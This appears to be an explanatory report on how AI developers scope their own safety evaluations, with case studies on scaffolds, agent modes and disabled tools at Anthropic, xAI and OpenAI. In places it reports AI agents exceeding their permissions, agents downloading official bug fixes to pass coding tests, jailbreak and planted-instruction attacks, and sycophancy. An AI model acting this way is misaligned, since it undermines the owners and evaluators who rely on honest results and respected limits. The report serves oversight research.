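# How AI Developers Set the Scope of Their Own Safety Evaluations, and What Environmental Law Suggests

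## What the scope of a safety evaluation is and who sets it

Companies that build the most capable AI models, known as frontier models, test them for dangerous abilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon or break into a computer network. These tests are called safety evaluations. The scope of an evaluation defines which version of the model is tested, how it is set up, which uses and risks are considered, and how long the result holds. The company that built the model usually sets the scope.

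A developer has to draw a boundary around its evaluation somewhere, because nobody can test a model in every setting where people will use it. But the danger may lie in a setting the developer leaves out. Scope gaming means drawing the boundary so that a review comes out more favourable than a review of the whole system would, whether the developer does this on purpose or without noticing.

### From training run to product

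During a frontier model's initial training run, computers adjust billions of numbers until the model predicts text well. Engineers save copies along the way, called checkpoints, and two checkpoints from the same run can behave quite differently. Post-training then teaches the model to follow instructions, refuse some requests and work through hard problems. Developers increasingly find their gains in ability at this stage, according to heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026*, an article on the international expert report of that name. A checkpoint from before post-training may therefore be much weaker than the model customers get.

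If a family wants help booking a summer holiday, a model alone, behind a chat window, can suggest a route. With tools, which are functions a model can call, such as web browsing, code execution or file access, it can look up ferry times and fill in the payment page. A scaffold is software around the model that lets it plan, call tools, keep notes or work with copies of itself. With a scaffold, the model can keep track of the family's dates, find that the ferry is full and start again from another port. Many products also have modes, such as a setting in which the model reasons for longer before it answers, which may catch a clash of dates that a quicker mode misses. The family thinks of all this as one assistant, so a tester who only types questions about ferry ports into the bare model has tested only part of what the family uses.

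The result of a test also depends on elicitation, the effort made to bring out the most a model can do. Someone who asks once for an itinerary and gets a vague one might conclude that the model cannot plan a trip, while someone who rewrites the request, supplies the dates and allows twenty attempts concludes that it can. In tests for dangerous abilities, too little effort underestimates the risk, since a person bent on misuse will also keep trying.

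The difference between a bare model and the product built on it has grown. In announcing a revision of its safety rules, Anthropic (2026), which makes the Claude models, said that language models were essentially chat interfaces when it wrote the first version in September 2023. They now browse the web, run code and carry out long chains of actions.

Those rules are an example of a safety framework, which is a developer's published account of when it tests for severe risks and what it does when a model reaches a threshold. A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability at which the framework requires added safeguards. For the holiday assistant, the framework might require the developer to add a customer confirmation step once the model can complete a payment unaided. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) sets a threshold for systems that could significantly help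 people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use chemical or biological weapons with catastrophic potential.

When a model goes on sale, the developer usually publishes a system card, a report on the model's tests and safeguards. Unlike the framework, which sets rules for all releases, the card describes only one.

Governments have started to rely on developers' safety frameworks. Signatories to the European Union's code of practice must supply a framework to the EU's AI Office, according to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025). California's law SB 53 requires large developers to publish one, with fines of up to $1 million for each violation of a company's own framework. Stelling, Murray and colleagues add that it remains unclear what counts as a violation.

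### Five boundaries

A developer planning an evaluation must decide which version of the model to test and in what configuration, which releases require a test, which uses to consider, and which category to put the model in.

A developer's choice of which model version to test can make the results look worse as well as better. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 describes a simulated covert influence campaign that the company ran on a "helpful-only" variant, which had reduced safety training. Such a variant shows roughly what the model could do if its refusals failed, so a reader concerned about misuse should welcome the choice. Testing an early checkpoint that lacks some of the final model's skills would instead understate what the model could do.

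Configuration means everything around that version: tools, scaffold, mode, safeguards, and the amount of elicitation. Anthropic tested Opus 5.5 in coding and computer-use settings without the extra safeguards it applies in production, and found that the model refused malicious requests less often than any other model the company had evaluated. This result does not show how often a malicious request would get through the product, which needs a separate test. Readers can only tell the two apart if the developer describes the configuration, and many give little detail. *Audit Cards* (Staufer, Yang and colleagues, 2025) scored 20 evaluation reports from 2023 to 2025 on how fully they disclosed each aspect of the work, from zero to two. The average was 1.25 for what the evaluators had tested, but 0.35 for the access and resources they had, and only some reports gave details of the scaffold. These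 scores measure disclosure, so a well-run test with a terse write-up would also score badly.

Staufer and colleagues want evaluators to state in advance when a result will expire, and give substantial further training, changed system components and a new context of use as possible triggers. Developers' frameworks tend to leave more to the developer's judgment. Google promises new evaluations when an update brings "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance" (quoted in Gallagher, *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*), which leaves Google to decide what is meaningful. In its recommendations for the whole industry, Anthropic notes that one analysis might cover a broad category of models, with no new analysis for each release.

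Developers can reasonably skip tests that a change does not affect. If the holiday assistant gets new icons, for example, nobody needs to repeat the payment tests. Citing the evaluation of an earlier or related model instead of running a new one is called reliance, and it is justified only to the extent that the two models are similar. It also depends on the baseline, the state against which the developer measures the change. Ten small updates may each look trivial compared with the previous version but add up to a large change from the last model that anyone tested in full.

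The main question about which uses to evaluate is whether to include the developer's internal use of its models, since staff may work with a model for months before any customer sees it. Anthropic's periodic risk reports cover all its public models, but they cover internal models only when the company determines that these could pose significant risks beyond those of the public models (Williams and Freund, *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*). This condition matters in practice. SC Media's *Anthropic details new AI model, raises risk assessment for internal system tampering* (2026) described an unreleased system, "Model 2", that was more capable than the company's Claude Mythos 5 and heavily used inside the company. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) included it.

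The last boundary is the category in which the developer places the model. Even a flawless test has little effect if the strict rule does not apply to that category. The choice can depend on the model's ability or its intended use. Anthropic placed Opus 5.5 above its threshold for help with known chemical and biological weapons but below its threshold for novel ones, because the model still had weaknesses that had kept an earlier model out of the higher class. According to Gallagher, xAI held that its limit on dishonesty did not apply to a model meant for coding.

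### Who decides

The developer makes the initial decision on all five points, and often the final one. Stelling and colleagues scored twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in fields such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic's scored highest at 34%, Cohere's scored lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. They attribute the low scores partly to phrases such as "may consider" and "as appropriate", which leave outsiders unable to tell whether a company has kept its commitments. They acknowledge that the benchmark is demanding for such a young field. It also measures what companies have written down, which may differ from what they do.

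Outside reviewers help, but the developer also sets limits on their work. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, worked solely from Anthropic's internal version of the report for their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Anthropic could veto their review or redact any part of it, though it redacted nothing. Reviewers in this position can challenge the report's argument, but they have little means of finding out what a test would have shown in a set-up that the report leaves out.

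That may be changing. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, the company's chief executive, Amodei (2026), wrote that the company had begun working with embedded evaluators, outsiders with access like that of employees. This access would let them see which configurations the company had skipped, but they might not be able to make it test those configurations.

### Effect, incentive and intent

People who accuse a company of gaming an evaluation may mean that the scope hid a risk, that the developer stood to gain from the scope it chose, or that the developer chose the scope in order to gain. These claims about effect, incentive and intent call for different evidence, and each can be true without the next.

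In the earlier holiday assistant example, the rule requires a confirmation step for any model that can make a payment unaided. The developer tests the model with the payment tool switched off, reports that it cannot complete a payment, and then launches it with the tool switched on.

Establishing the effect requires running the test again with the tool switched on. If the model then pays for a ferry, the original scope left out something that mattered under the rule. Without that comparison, a critic can say only that the evaluation left something untested, and testing it might have revealed nothing. The size of the difference also matters, because a somewhat higher score that stays below the threshold would not have changed any decision.

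A reader can identify the incentive without running any tests, by checking what the rules would have required of the developer after the opposite finding, how much time and money that would have taken, and whether a launch was waiting on it. If the confirmation step would have taken two months to build and the summer season was about to start, the developer had a clear incentive. A developer that had tested everything scrupulously would have had the same one. Most developers have some incentive of this sort most of the time, so pointing it out shows little about any single case.

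Evidence of intent is inside the company, and outsiders seldom have any of it. If a manager wrote a message asking for the tool to stay off because the model would otherwise fail, that would prove intent, and testimony might too. A long series of convenient choices would suggest intent if the inconvenient test was inexpensive and ready to use each time.

A narrow scope can also have many innocent explanations. Testing takes money and staff time, and the payment tool may not have existed when the tests began. Test questions can leak into a model's training data, so that a high score reflects memory, and a careful evaluator will drop a contaminated test even though this narrows the scope. Testing methods are also immature. Anthropic wrote that its models now pass most of the quick biology tests, so it can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low, but that these tests fall well short of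 showing that the risk is high. The company supported a long laboratory trial to find out more, but more powerful models are available by the time such studies finish.

An innocent reason for leaving something out of a safety evaluation clears the developer of bad intent, but the omission has the same effect. If the developer left the payment tool out of the evaluation because of a tight budget, the assistant can still spend the family's money in ways the evaluation didn't test.

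### Karnofsky's account of the pressure at Anthropic

Outsiders normally have to infer a developer's incentives, but Holden Karnofsky described one from inside Anthropic. He helped METR develop the idea of policies like Anthropic's safety framework in 2023, joined the company full-time in January 2025 and led the work on version 3.0 of the framework, which came out on February 24, 2026. Earlier versions committed Anthropic to pausing development and deployment if it could not put the required safeguards in place before its models reached the next level, though they included an escape clause in case competitors did not hold to similar standards, as Williams and Freund point out.

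Karnofsky's account concerns the upper thresholds, for weapons of mass destruction and for the automation of AI research. Anthropic's leaders thought models might well cross them within about two years, and he saw no way to have the matching safeguards ready by then without a pause or something close to it. Declaring that a model had crossed a threshold could therefore have hurt the company badly, and in his view the public would have gained little. He felt enormous pressure to find that the models lacked the relevant abilities and that the safeguards were on course to be strong enough. He did not think Anthropic had made unreasonable decisions. Gallagher, who writes for the Midas Project, a group that tracks companies' departures from their safety policies, reports both the pressure and that judgment.

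Karnofsky's admission is about as good evidence of the incentive as outsiders are likely to get, because he was close to the decisions and the admission does not obviously help his employer. However, he was defending the new policy, and one of his main arguments for it was the distorting effect of the old one. His assurance about the judgments themselves is weaker evidence, because he was advising on the policy at the time and outsiders cannot repeat those judgments. In Anthropic's favour, it applied stricter safeguards in May 2025 when it could not rule out that its models had reached a lower threshold for weapons. But Anthropic also describes those safeguards as affordable, and the pressure Karnofsky describes came from thresholds where the safeguards were not.

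Version 3.0 dropped the pause commitment, which removed much of the penalty for an unwelcome finding. Karnofsky expected this to make honest reporting easier. The one telling case since then concerns the threshold for automated research. Anthropic counts this threshold as met if, among other conditions, it observes or expects a doubling in the pace of AI progress that is plausibly due in large part to automation. In its August 2026 risk report, the company put the acceleration at less than a factor of two. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. According to *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), METR's reviewers calculated a factor of 1.97 from the private version of the report, although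 most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking that the threshold had not yet been crossed.

Five days after that review, on November 10, Anthropic told prospective investors that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models. Under the old policy, that statement would have had serious consequences for the company. The episode fits Karnofsky's argument, but securities law also put pressure on Anthropic to disclose, because it punishes companies that leave material facts out of a prospectus. Anthropic could still choose to pause after the commitment ended. Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that on November 30 the company announced it had halted the general release of new advanced models so that safety measures could keep up.

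### Environmental review

Long before anyone tested an AI model, governments asked for similar studies, written before a decision and often by an interested party. An environmental impact assessment describes a proposed project, such as a dam or an airport, its likely effects, the alternatives and the ways to reduce the harm. In the United States, the National Environmental Policy Act, in force since 1970, requires a federal agency to prepare a detailed statement before it takes, funds or permits a major action that would significantly affect the environment. The agency is responsible for the document, but consultants often draft it, and since 2023 the law has let a project's sponsor prepare it under the agency's supervision. In the European Union, the developer writes the report and a public authority examines it. The American statute requires the agency to examine a project's harm before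 deciding, though it does not forbid harmful projects, so it matters what counts as part of the project.

Sponsors had good reason to keep that definition narrow. A full statement can take years and gives opponents something to challenge in court, while a project below a certain size, or without significant effects, gets a short review or none. Someone who wants to build forty kilometres of road can present it as four ten-kilometre roads, each with modest effects, and once the first is open, the next is harder to refuse. American lawyers call this segmentation, or piecemealing in California, and in Europe it is usually called salami slicing. Here too, sponsors can have innocent reasons for dividing a project, since money arrives in stages, later phases may never happen, and a bypass can be worth building by itself. Courts have mostly dealt with the problem by asking whether the pieces belong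 together, which they can decide without determining the sponsor's intent.

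## Experiments on how agent scaffolds change test results

A court that suspects a sponsor of splitting a road project into pieces can look at a map of the whole route. Readers of an AI evaluation usually have no equivalent. If the developer tested the model without its scaffold, readers cannot tell from the results whether the scaffold would have changed the scores. Researchers can find out by keeping the model fixed, changing the software around it and comparing the scores. Several groups did this in 2026, and their results differ widely, partly because some measured how safely a model behaves and others measured how much it can do.

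### Six models in three scaffolds

In *Safety Under Scaffolding*, Gringras (2026) put the same questions to six models in a direct call (the model receives the question and answers it) and through three scaffolds. The models, in their February 2026 versions, were DeepSeek V3.2, Mistral Large 2, Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, Google's Gemini 3 Pro, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6.

The ReAct scaffold lets a model alternate between reasoning and using a tool for up to five rounds, though the only tools here were a calculator, a scratchpad and a search of the question's text. In the multi-agent scaffold, a second copy of the model criticises the answer, and the original may then revise it once. In the map-reduce scaffold, the model splits a question into smaller ones, and each goes to a separate call, or worker, that receives only that piece. A final call receives the original question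 and combines the workers' replies.

Four benchmarks, or sets of questions, measured safety. BBQ (800 questions) tests for social bias, often by asking about a passage that does not contain the answer, so the unbiased reply is that it is impossible to tell. TruthfulQA (817) tests whether a model repeats popular misconceptions. A mix of two refusal tests (500) checks whether a model refuses harmful requests but answers harmless ones that look alarming. The last set (500) measures sycophancy, the tendency to agree with whatever opinion the user expresses.

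Gringras ran every question through all four set-ups, so he could subtract the share of safe answers in direct calls from the share under each scaffold. He registered the analysis in advance, including a rule that a scaffold counted as equivalent to a direct call if the plausible range of the difference was within 2 percentage points of zero. He analysed 60,112 answers. Gemini 3 Pro has no results for sycophancy because those answers turned out to be from an older model, Gemini 2.5 Pro.

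Models gave safe answers to 75.9% of direct calls, 75.1% under ReAct and 75.0% with the critic, so both scaffolds met the test of equivalence. Under map-reduce, the rate fell 7.3 points to 68.6%, or roughly one extra unsafe answer for every 14 questions. "Unsafe" here includes repeating a popular misconception, which is what TruthfulQA tests for, and map-reduce caused its largest drop on that test, at 19.3 points. Its scores on the refusal tests rose by 8.4 points.

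The averages also hide large differences between models. The table gives each model's share of safe answers in direct calls, then the change in percentage points under each scaffold. The last column covers only the sycophancy questions, where a minus sign means the model gave in to the user more often.

| Model | Direct | ReAct | Critic | Map-reduce | Map-reduce, sycophancy only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
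| Claude Opus 4.6 | 85.2% | −2.0 | −1.3 | −15.5 | −16.8 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 70.2% | +1.0 | +0.6 | −15.1 | −4.2 |
| GPT-5.2 | 73.4% | −0.8 | −3.9 | −6.9 | +3.3 |
| Mistral Large 2 | 72.9% | −2.8 | −3.9 | −6.1 | +1.2 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 89.6% | −2.3 | −0.2 | +0.8 | no data |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 67.0% | +2.4 | +3.8 | +0.9 | +18.8 |

In the sycophancy test, map-reduce lowered the rate at which Opus 4.6 resisted the user from 49.0% to 32.2% and raised Llama 4's rate from 11.0% to 29.8%. The combined result for the five models moved by only 0.4 points, so someone who saw just that figure would conclude that the scaffold made no difference.

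Even the critic, which passed the equivalence test, had a marked effect on some questions. When a BBQ passage contained the answer, adding the critic cut accuracy from 84.9% to 67.9%. A follow-up experiment suggests that the wording of the instructions explains the drop. Gringras ran chains of four calls that differed only in their instructions. Accuracy on BBQ moved by less than 4 points with mild instructions, but forceful instructions to look for bias lowered it in all six models, by between 2.3 points (Opus 4.6) and 22.0 points (Mistral). The models had become too ready to say that the passage did not contain the answer. A system card that gives only the type of scaffold therefore omits the wording of its prompts, which can matter more than the number of calls.

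### How much of the loss comes from the question format

Three of the four benchmarks are multiple-choice, and map-reduce tends to drop the answer options. When Gringras recorded what passed between the calls, he found signs of the options in 75 of the 150 inputs to the splitting step but in no more than five of the inputs to any one worker, so the workers were in effect answering open-ended questions.

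Question format alone changes the scores. In a separate experiment, five models answered 220 questions in both multiple-choice and open-ended form. With open-ended questions, they scored 4.8 points higher on bias, 5.7 higher on truthfulness and 19.6 higher on sycophancy, but 9.2 points lower on MMLU, a general knowledge test included for comparison. GPT-5.2's bias score rose from 90.0% to 99.2%, so a developer could improve its published figure considerably just by removing the answer options. Some of the gap may come from the marking, because software read off the multiple-choice answers while another AI model judged the open-ended ones.

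Bias and truthfulness scores probably fell under map-reduce because the final call still has to choose among the answer options, using replies from workers that were not given them. The change of format does not explain the loss, since removing the options should by itself have raised these scores.

Gringras tested this more directly by giving the options back to every worker on 200 bias and truthfulness questions. Opus 4.6 gave 189 safe answers when called directly, 157 under ordinary map-reduce and 186 with the options restored, recovering 91% of the loss. DeepSeek recovered 66%, Mistral 63%, GPT-5.2 40% and Llama 4 none. Across the five models, map-reduce reduced the number of safe answers by 173 out of 1,000, and restoring the options recovered 103.

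About three-fifths of the apparent loss of safety on these two benchmarks went away once the scaffold passed the options to the workers. This estimate is rough because the repaired scaffold also told the workers to consider the options, and Gringras does not claim to have separated the effect of the new instructions from that of the new format. The remaining two-fifths is not necessarily a real decline in safety either. In a small trial with DeepSeek on 50 bias questions, a commercial map-reduce chain whose workers saw the original question lost 4 points, while the version in the main study lost 28, which also suggests that missing context caused much of the loss.

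A company that runs multiple-choice work through that exact scaffold would see the full loss, but much of it may be an artifact of the test rather than evidence that models become more biased inside an agent. The experiment's benchmarks don't cover weapons, hacking or the other severe risks in safety frameworks, and its agents could not browse the web or change a file. Gringras also built the test software mainly with Opus 4.6, one of the models tested, though map-reduce still lowers scores by 5.6 points when that model's results are excluded.

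### Agents that can take actions

Liu, Guo and colleagues (2026) wrote 210 tasks for agents in fields such as finance, healthcare and software. They placed files and tools within the agent's reach that it had no permission to use, and logged every step it took. To compare scaffolds, they ran the same model in OpenClaw, a general-purpose agent scaffold, and in the model maker's own product.

Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.43 out of 1 for staying within its permissions in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, compared with 0.34 in OpenClaw. GPT-5.4 scored lower in OpenAI's Codex (0.34) than in OpenClaw (0.53). Both models completed more of the work in their maker's product, but GPT-5.4 also took many more actions there, which gave it more chances to exceed its permissions. An evaluation run only in OpenClaw would therefore have overstated GPT-5.4's safety in Codex and understated Opus 4.6's in Claude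 Code. *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects* (Neumann and Singh, 2026) argues more generally that audits of separate components miss what happens when the components interact.

### What a model can do

Behaviour scores estimate how often a model does the wrong thing, but the thresholds in safety frameworks mostly concern capability, meaning the most a model can do. A scaffold can push a model past a capability threshold without changing how safely it behaves.

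*The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (Zhang, Motaali and colleagues, 2026) cites work from 2024 that raised scores on SWE-bench, a test in which models fix bugs in real software, by changing only the scaffold. The newer experiments are better controlled, and not all of them find a gain.

Some of the clearest gains come from inference compute, the computing power a model uses while it works on a task. Researchers usually count it in tokens, the fragments of text a model reads and writes. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) ran six models from Anthropic and OpenAI in the same scaffold and measured how scores changed when the models used more tokens than published tests normally allow. Going from 1 million to 10 million tokens added an average of 11.7 points on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems.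 Going from 64,000 to 5 million added 11.9 points on Humanity's Last Exam, which tests expert knowledge across many subjects. But raising the usual allowance more than 600-fold added only 0.3 points on HealthBench, a medical test. SWE-Bench Pro, a harder version of SWE-bench, also gained 0.3 points, but testers already allowed about 16 million tokens on it, so scores had less room to rise.

The large gains are less certain than they look. McFadyen and colleagues used only 12 FrontierMath problems, and the gain on them has a margin of plus or minus 11 points. They also let models submit many answers and counted a problem as solved if any answer was right, which overstates how useful a model would be to someone who can't tell which answer is right. In half the runs, the model received feedback on whether each answer was correct. The gain on Humanity's Last Exam was 15.5 points with this feedback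 and 8.3 without it. Such feedback is fairly realistic for a hacking task, since an attacker can see whether the break-in worked.

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), where most of the same researchers work, also found some of the largest effects in hacking. AISI measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task the model completes 80% of the time, based on how long a skilled person would need. In AISI's *More compute, more capability*, one recent model's horizon on hacking tasks rose from about 40 minutes with a limit of 2.5 million tokens to about four hours with 50 million. Newer models gained more from the extra tokens than older ones did, so an evaluator who keeps the same token limit from year to year will tend to underestimate each generation by more than the last.

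Changing the scaffold itself has less predictable results. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) ("harness" is another word for scaffold) reports that Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% on SWE-Bench Pro in a standard scaffold and 55.4% in Claude Code. But METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) found that Claude Code did not increase the same model's time horizon compared with METR's own scaffolds. Perhaps METR's scaffolds were already good enough that a specialised product could add little. If so, how much of a product's capability a test misses depends on the scaffold the tester used in its place, as well as on the product.

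Luck may explain part of such gaps, and *What Does a Harness Buy?* (Liu and Han, 2026) measures how much. The study ran seven models through three coding scaffolds (Claude Code, OpenCode and the very simple mini-SWE-agent) and repeated runs with nothing changed. On the hardest 45 tasks, swapping the scaffold changed the outcome of 13% of tasks in a typical comparison, and rerunning the same scaffold also changed 13%. On a larger set of tasks, most differences between two scaffolds were within 5 points. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 95.1% in Claude Code, 93.4% in OpenCode and 93.1% in mini-SWE-agent, so testing it only in the simplest scaffold would have understated its best score by 2 points.

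Two models' scores did differ clearly between scaffolds. Qwen3.8-27B scored 8 to 9 points lower in OpenCode than in the other two scaffolds, apparently because OpenCode did not let the model continue after it reached the limit on reply length. On the hardest tasks, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash scored 14 points higher in OpenCode than in mini-SWE-agent, which could not have been predicted from the Qwen3.8-27B result.

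*SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) found a similar result when it tested three models in three scaffolds on 642 tasks. The choice of scaffold explained 0.3% of the variation in results, and the choice of model explained 2.7%. Scaffolds may matter less in coding than in other tasks, however, because current models can do most of the work with only a command line. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) measured the agreement between scaffolds on which models are best, on a scale where 1 is full agreement. It found 0.85 on CORE-Bench Hard, which tests reproducing published research, and 0.15 on Online-Mind2Web, which tests using websites, though the second figure is very imprecise.

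Tools can also invalidate a test. In early runs, Liu and Han let their agents use the web, and in 71% of the DeepSeek and Qwen attempts the agent downloaded the official fix for the bug it was supposed to repair. Liu and Han threw those runs away and cut off the network, which narrowed the scope of their test and made the result more accurate.

A scaffold can also do so much of the work that the choice of model hardly affects the score. Zhang and colleagues examined a data-collection benchmark whose scaffold handled retries, removed duplicates and submitted the final answer. Two leading models both scored 97.5 out of 100, and a script with no AI model scored 96.8. When the researchers made the models do this work themselves and checked the data the models submitted, scores ranged from 0 to 0.974 out of 1. Readers can learn little about a model from a high score in a scaffold like the original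 one, because the score reflects the whole system.

### A worked example

In this invented example, a safety framework requires extra safeguards once a model can solve half of a set of 200 hacking exercises. The model solves 84 (42%) when called directly with one attempt per exercise, and 114 (57%) in a scaffold that provides a command line and a notebook and allows retries. With 200 exercises, chance could shift either score by about 7 percentage points, so the direct score is probably below the threshold and the scaffolded score is probably above it. Repeat runs give 43% and 56%, so the gap is unlikely to be luck.

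The direct result shows only that the model solves fewer than half of these exercises with one attempt and no tools. The model may still reach the threshold with a scaffold, which a customer with programming skills can write in an afternoon or download, even if the developer sells only the bare model.

The scaffolded result supports a stronger conclusion. If the threshold concerns what people could do with the model, one realistic set-up that passes is enough to show that the model has reached it, whereas a failure rules out only that set-up and perhaps weaker ones. A better scaffold or more tokens might raise the score above 57%. The developer's own product might still fail, because it may lack a command line or block such requests. Someone should also run the same scaffold with a much weaker model. If that model also solves 55%, most of the score comes from the scaffold, and safeguards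 on the stronger model alone would not remove the danger.

Suppose instead that the scaffolded score had been 44%. The developer would still have left the scaffold out, with the same incentive, but the omission would have hidden a difference of only two percentage points. An outsider who sees only the 42% score cannot tell which case is true.

AISI's figures show that the first case is realistic. If a framework had set its threshold at one hour of skilled hacking work, the model with the 40-minute horizon would have been below it with 2.5 million tokens and far above it with 50 million.

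A scaffold's effect ranges from none to large depending on the model and the task, so a developer that wants to leave one out has to try it first. AISI recommends raising the compute limit until the score stops rising, and treating the score as a minimum if it is still rising. A scaffold trial needs enough tasks to detect a difference. Liu and Han calculate that a comparison on 45 tasks detects a true gap of a dozen points only about half the time, and that detecting a 5-point gap 80% of the time takes about 445 tasks. A developer could therefore try a scaffold on a few dozen tasks, see no gain, and leave it out of the full evaluation in good faith, even though it would have raised the model's score by 15 points and put it over the threshold.

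## Agent modes and tools left out of published tests at xAI and OpenAI

Some products have a scaffold built in. xAI's Grok 4.20 can run as a single agent or as several agents that work on a request together. xAI had already launched a similar multi-agent system, Grok 4 Heavy, in July 2025, according to VentureBeat's *Elon Musk introduced Grok 4 last night*. But most of the safety results in xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026), published nine months later, cover only the single agent.

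### Which Grok 4.20 results cover both modes

xAI explains at the start of the card that its tests use the single agent unless stated. The tables hold 25 results for Grok 4.20, and six of them cover both modes. Those six come first below, followed by five of the 19 that cover the single agent alone.

| Test | What the figure measures | Single agent | Several agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat refusals | Harmful requests answered | 0.00 | 0.00 |
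| User jailbreak | The same, with a trick meant to defeat refusals | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| System jailbreak | The same, with another kind of trick | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Sycophancy, misleading hints | Answers changed after a misleading hint | 0.04 | 0.03 |
| Sycophancy, paired chats | Replies that shift with the user's stated belief | 0.35 | 0.38 |
| Calibration | Gap between stated confidence and accuracy | 0.19 | 0.26 |
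| AgentHarm | Violations on malicious tasks such as fraud | 0.30 | none given |
| AgentDojo | Successful attacks through planted instructions | 0.33 | none given |
| MASK | Lies told under pressure | 0.27 | none given |
| CyBench | Hacking challenges solved | 0.53 | none given |
| Virology Capabilities Test | Laboratory questions answered correctly | 0.54 | none given |

The other 14 single-agent results come from further tests of knowledge useful for weapons or hacking, a manipulation game, and an automated audit. The audit put the model in invented situations to see, among other things, whether it would help with misuse or act against its operator. None of the weapons-related tests has a multi-agent result.

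In all six tests with results for both modes, the model only answers questions. For tests that let the model act, xAI reported results only for the single agent. The two modes score almost the same on the chat tests, but they may not match when the model has a task to carry out, because two modes of an earlier model did not. xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025) compares that model with and without extended reasoning. The model answered 7% of harmful chat requests with the reasoning and 5% without it, but on AgentHarm, where it had tasks to carry out, the figures were 14% and 4%.

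### xAI's reasons

xAI gives a reason for only one of the gaps. The MASK test replaces the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation starts. In multi-agent mode each agent has instructions of its own, and xAI found that the replacement interferes with them. That is a fair objection, because a team of agents with scrambled instructions is no longer the product that customers use. It could also explain one row of the audit, where testers overrode the system prompt, but it doesn't explain the rest.

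It may not fully explain MASK either. xAI has a multi-agent result for "system jailbreak". If that attack goes into the system prompt, as the name suggests, the company had some way of changing the prompt in that mode, though adding text to the prompt may do less damage than replacing the prompt.

The omission of the weapons questions is harder to explain. xAI gave both modes the expert questions in Humanity's Last Exam to measure calibration, so multiple-choice questions about biology or chemistry should have posed few new technical problems. Running several agents presumably costs more than running one, which may have been the reason, but xAI does not mention cost.

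xAI also writes in the card, "We evaluate the model in both single-agent and multi-agent settings." This is true of the six results, but for the others, readers cannot tell whether xAI skipped the multi-agent test or ran it and left out the result. Outside evaluators might have filled some of the gaps, but they received an early version of the model, and xAI does not say which mode they used.

### Whether the hacking conclusion covers several agents

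xAI concluded that Grok 4.20 does not exceed "the current frontier of capabilities" on CyBench, and therefore that it does not substantially increase cybersecurity risk. The conclusion is about Grok 4.20 as a whole, while the score behind it, 53%, belongs to the single agent. Extending it to the multi-agent mode requires the assumption that a team of agents is not much better at hacking than one agent.

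xAI's own description of the product counts against that assumption. In the introduction to the card, it credits the model's "advanced reasoning and multi-agent capabilities" with state-of-the-art results on difficult benchmarks. The scaffold experiments found effects that ranged from none to large, and extra computing power helped particularly with hacking, so the assumption could be right or badly wrong.

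A single-agent score does not determine how well a team of agents would do. Suppose four agents attack each challenge separately, and the team succeeds if any one of them does. In challenges of this kind, a successful attacker finds a hidden piece of text, so the team would know which agent had won. A single-agent average of 53% could mean that every agent has a 53% chance on every challenge, in which case the team solves 95% of them. It could also mean that an agent always solves the same 53% of the challenges and never solves the rest, in which case four agents still solve 53%. Real agents share information and would get a different score, which only a multi-agent run could measure.

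xAI's conclusion that the single agent did not exceed the frontier is also hard to check. xAI compares Grok 4.20 only with its own Grok 4, which scored 43%, and gives no figure for the frontier.

The CyBench result therefore supports at most a conclusion about the single agent. This matters because developers can buy the multi-agent version separately. Cloudflare's *Grok 4.20 Multi-Agent* lists it as a separate model with function calling, which lets a customer connect it to other software.

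Whether the omission hid a risk is unknown, since nobody has published the comparison. xAI had an incentive to avoid a worse result, because its biology and chemistry scores had already led it to build filters for those subjects, and a high hacking score might have called for similar work. There is no evidence that it left the mode out for that reason. The company marked the gaps in its tables with dashes, but its conclusion did not distinguish between what it had tested and what it had not.

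### A biology test without a browser

Developers sometimes have a good reason to switch a tool off. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), which covers a model for coding agents, describes a biology test that the company ran without web browsing. Each of the 108 questions is about a laboratory procedure with a serious mistake planted in it. The model reads what went wrong in the experiment and has to explain how to fix the procedure. OpenAI adapted the questions from ProtocolQA, a published set, and compared the models with 19 scientists with doctorates and laboratory experience.

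Because the original questions are public, a model with a browser might find the answers online, and its score would then overstate how well it can repair an experiment. Evaluators call this contamination, and Liu and Han found with their coding agents that the worry is realistic.

Switching off the browser also prevents the searches that a real user would make. After a failed experiment, someone might look up the original procedure, an equipment manual or another laboratory's account of the same problem. These searches are not cheating, and a person intent on misuse would make them too. GPT-5.3-Codex scored below both the median expert (42%) and the experts' consensus answers (54%), but this result indicates roughly what the model can do from memory and reasoning, not what a person could achieve with the model and the web together. The Codex product has network access off by default, but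 users can turn it on for a project and choose which sites it may visit. The test matched the default and did not cover this stronger setting.

The omission probably changed little here. OpenAI was already treating the model as High in biology, the level in its framework that requires added safeguards, so a low score did not exempt the model from those safeguards. (The later dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex was about its safeguards.) The same omission would matter far more for a model just below the High threshold.

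### Ways to keep the browser on

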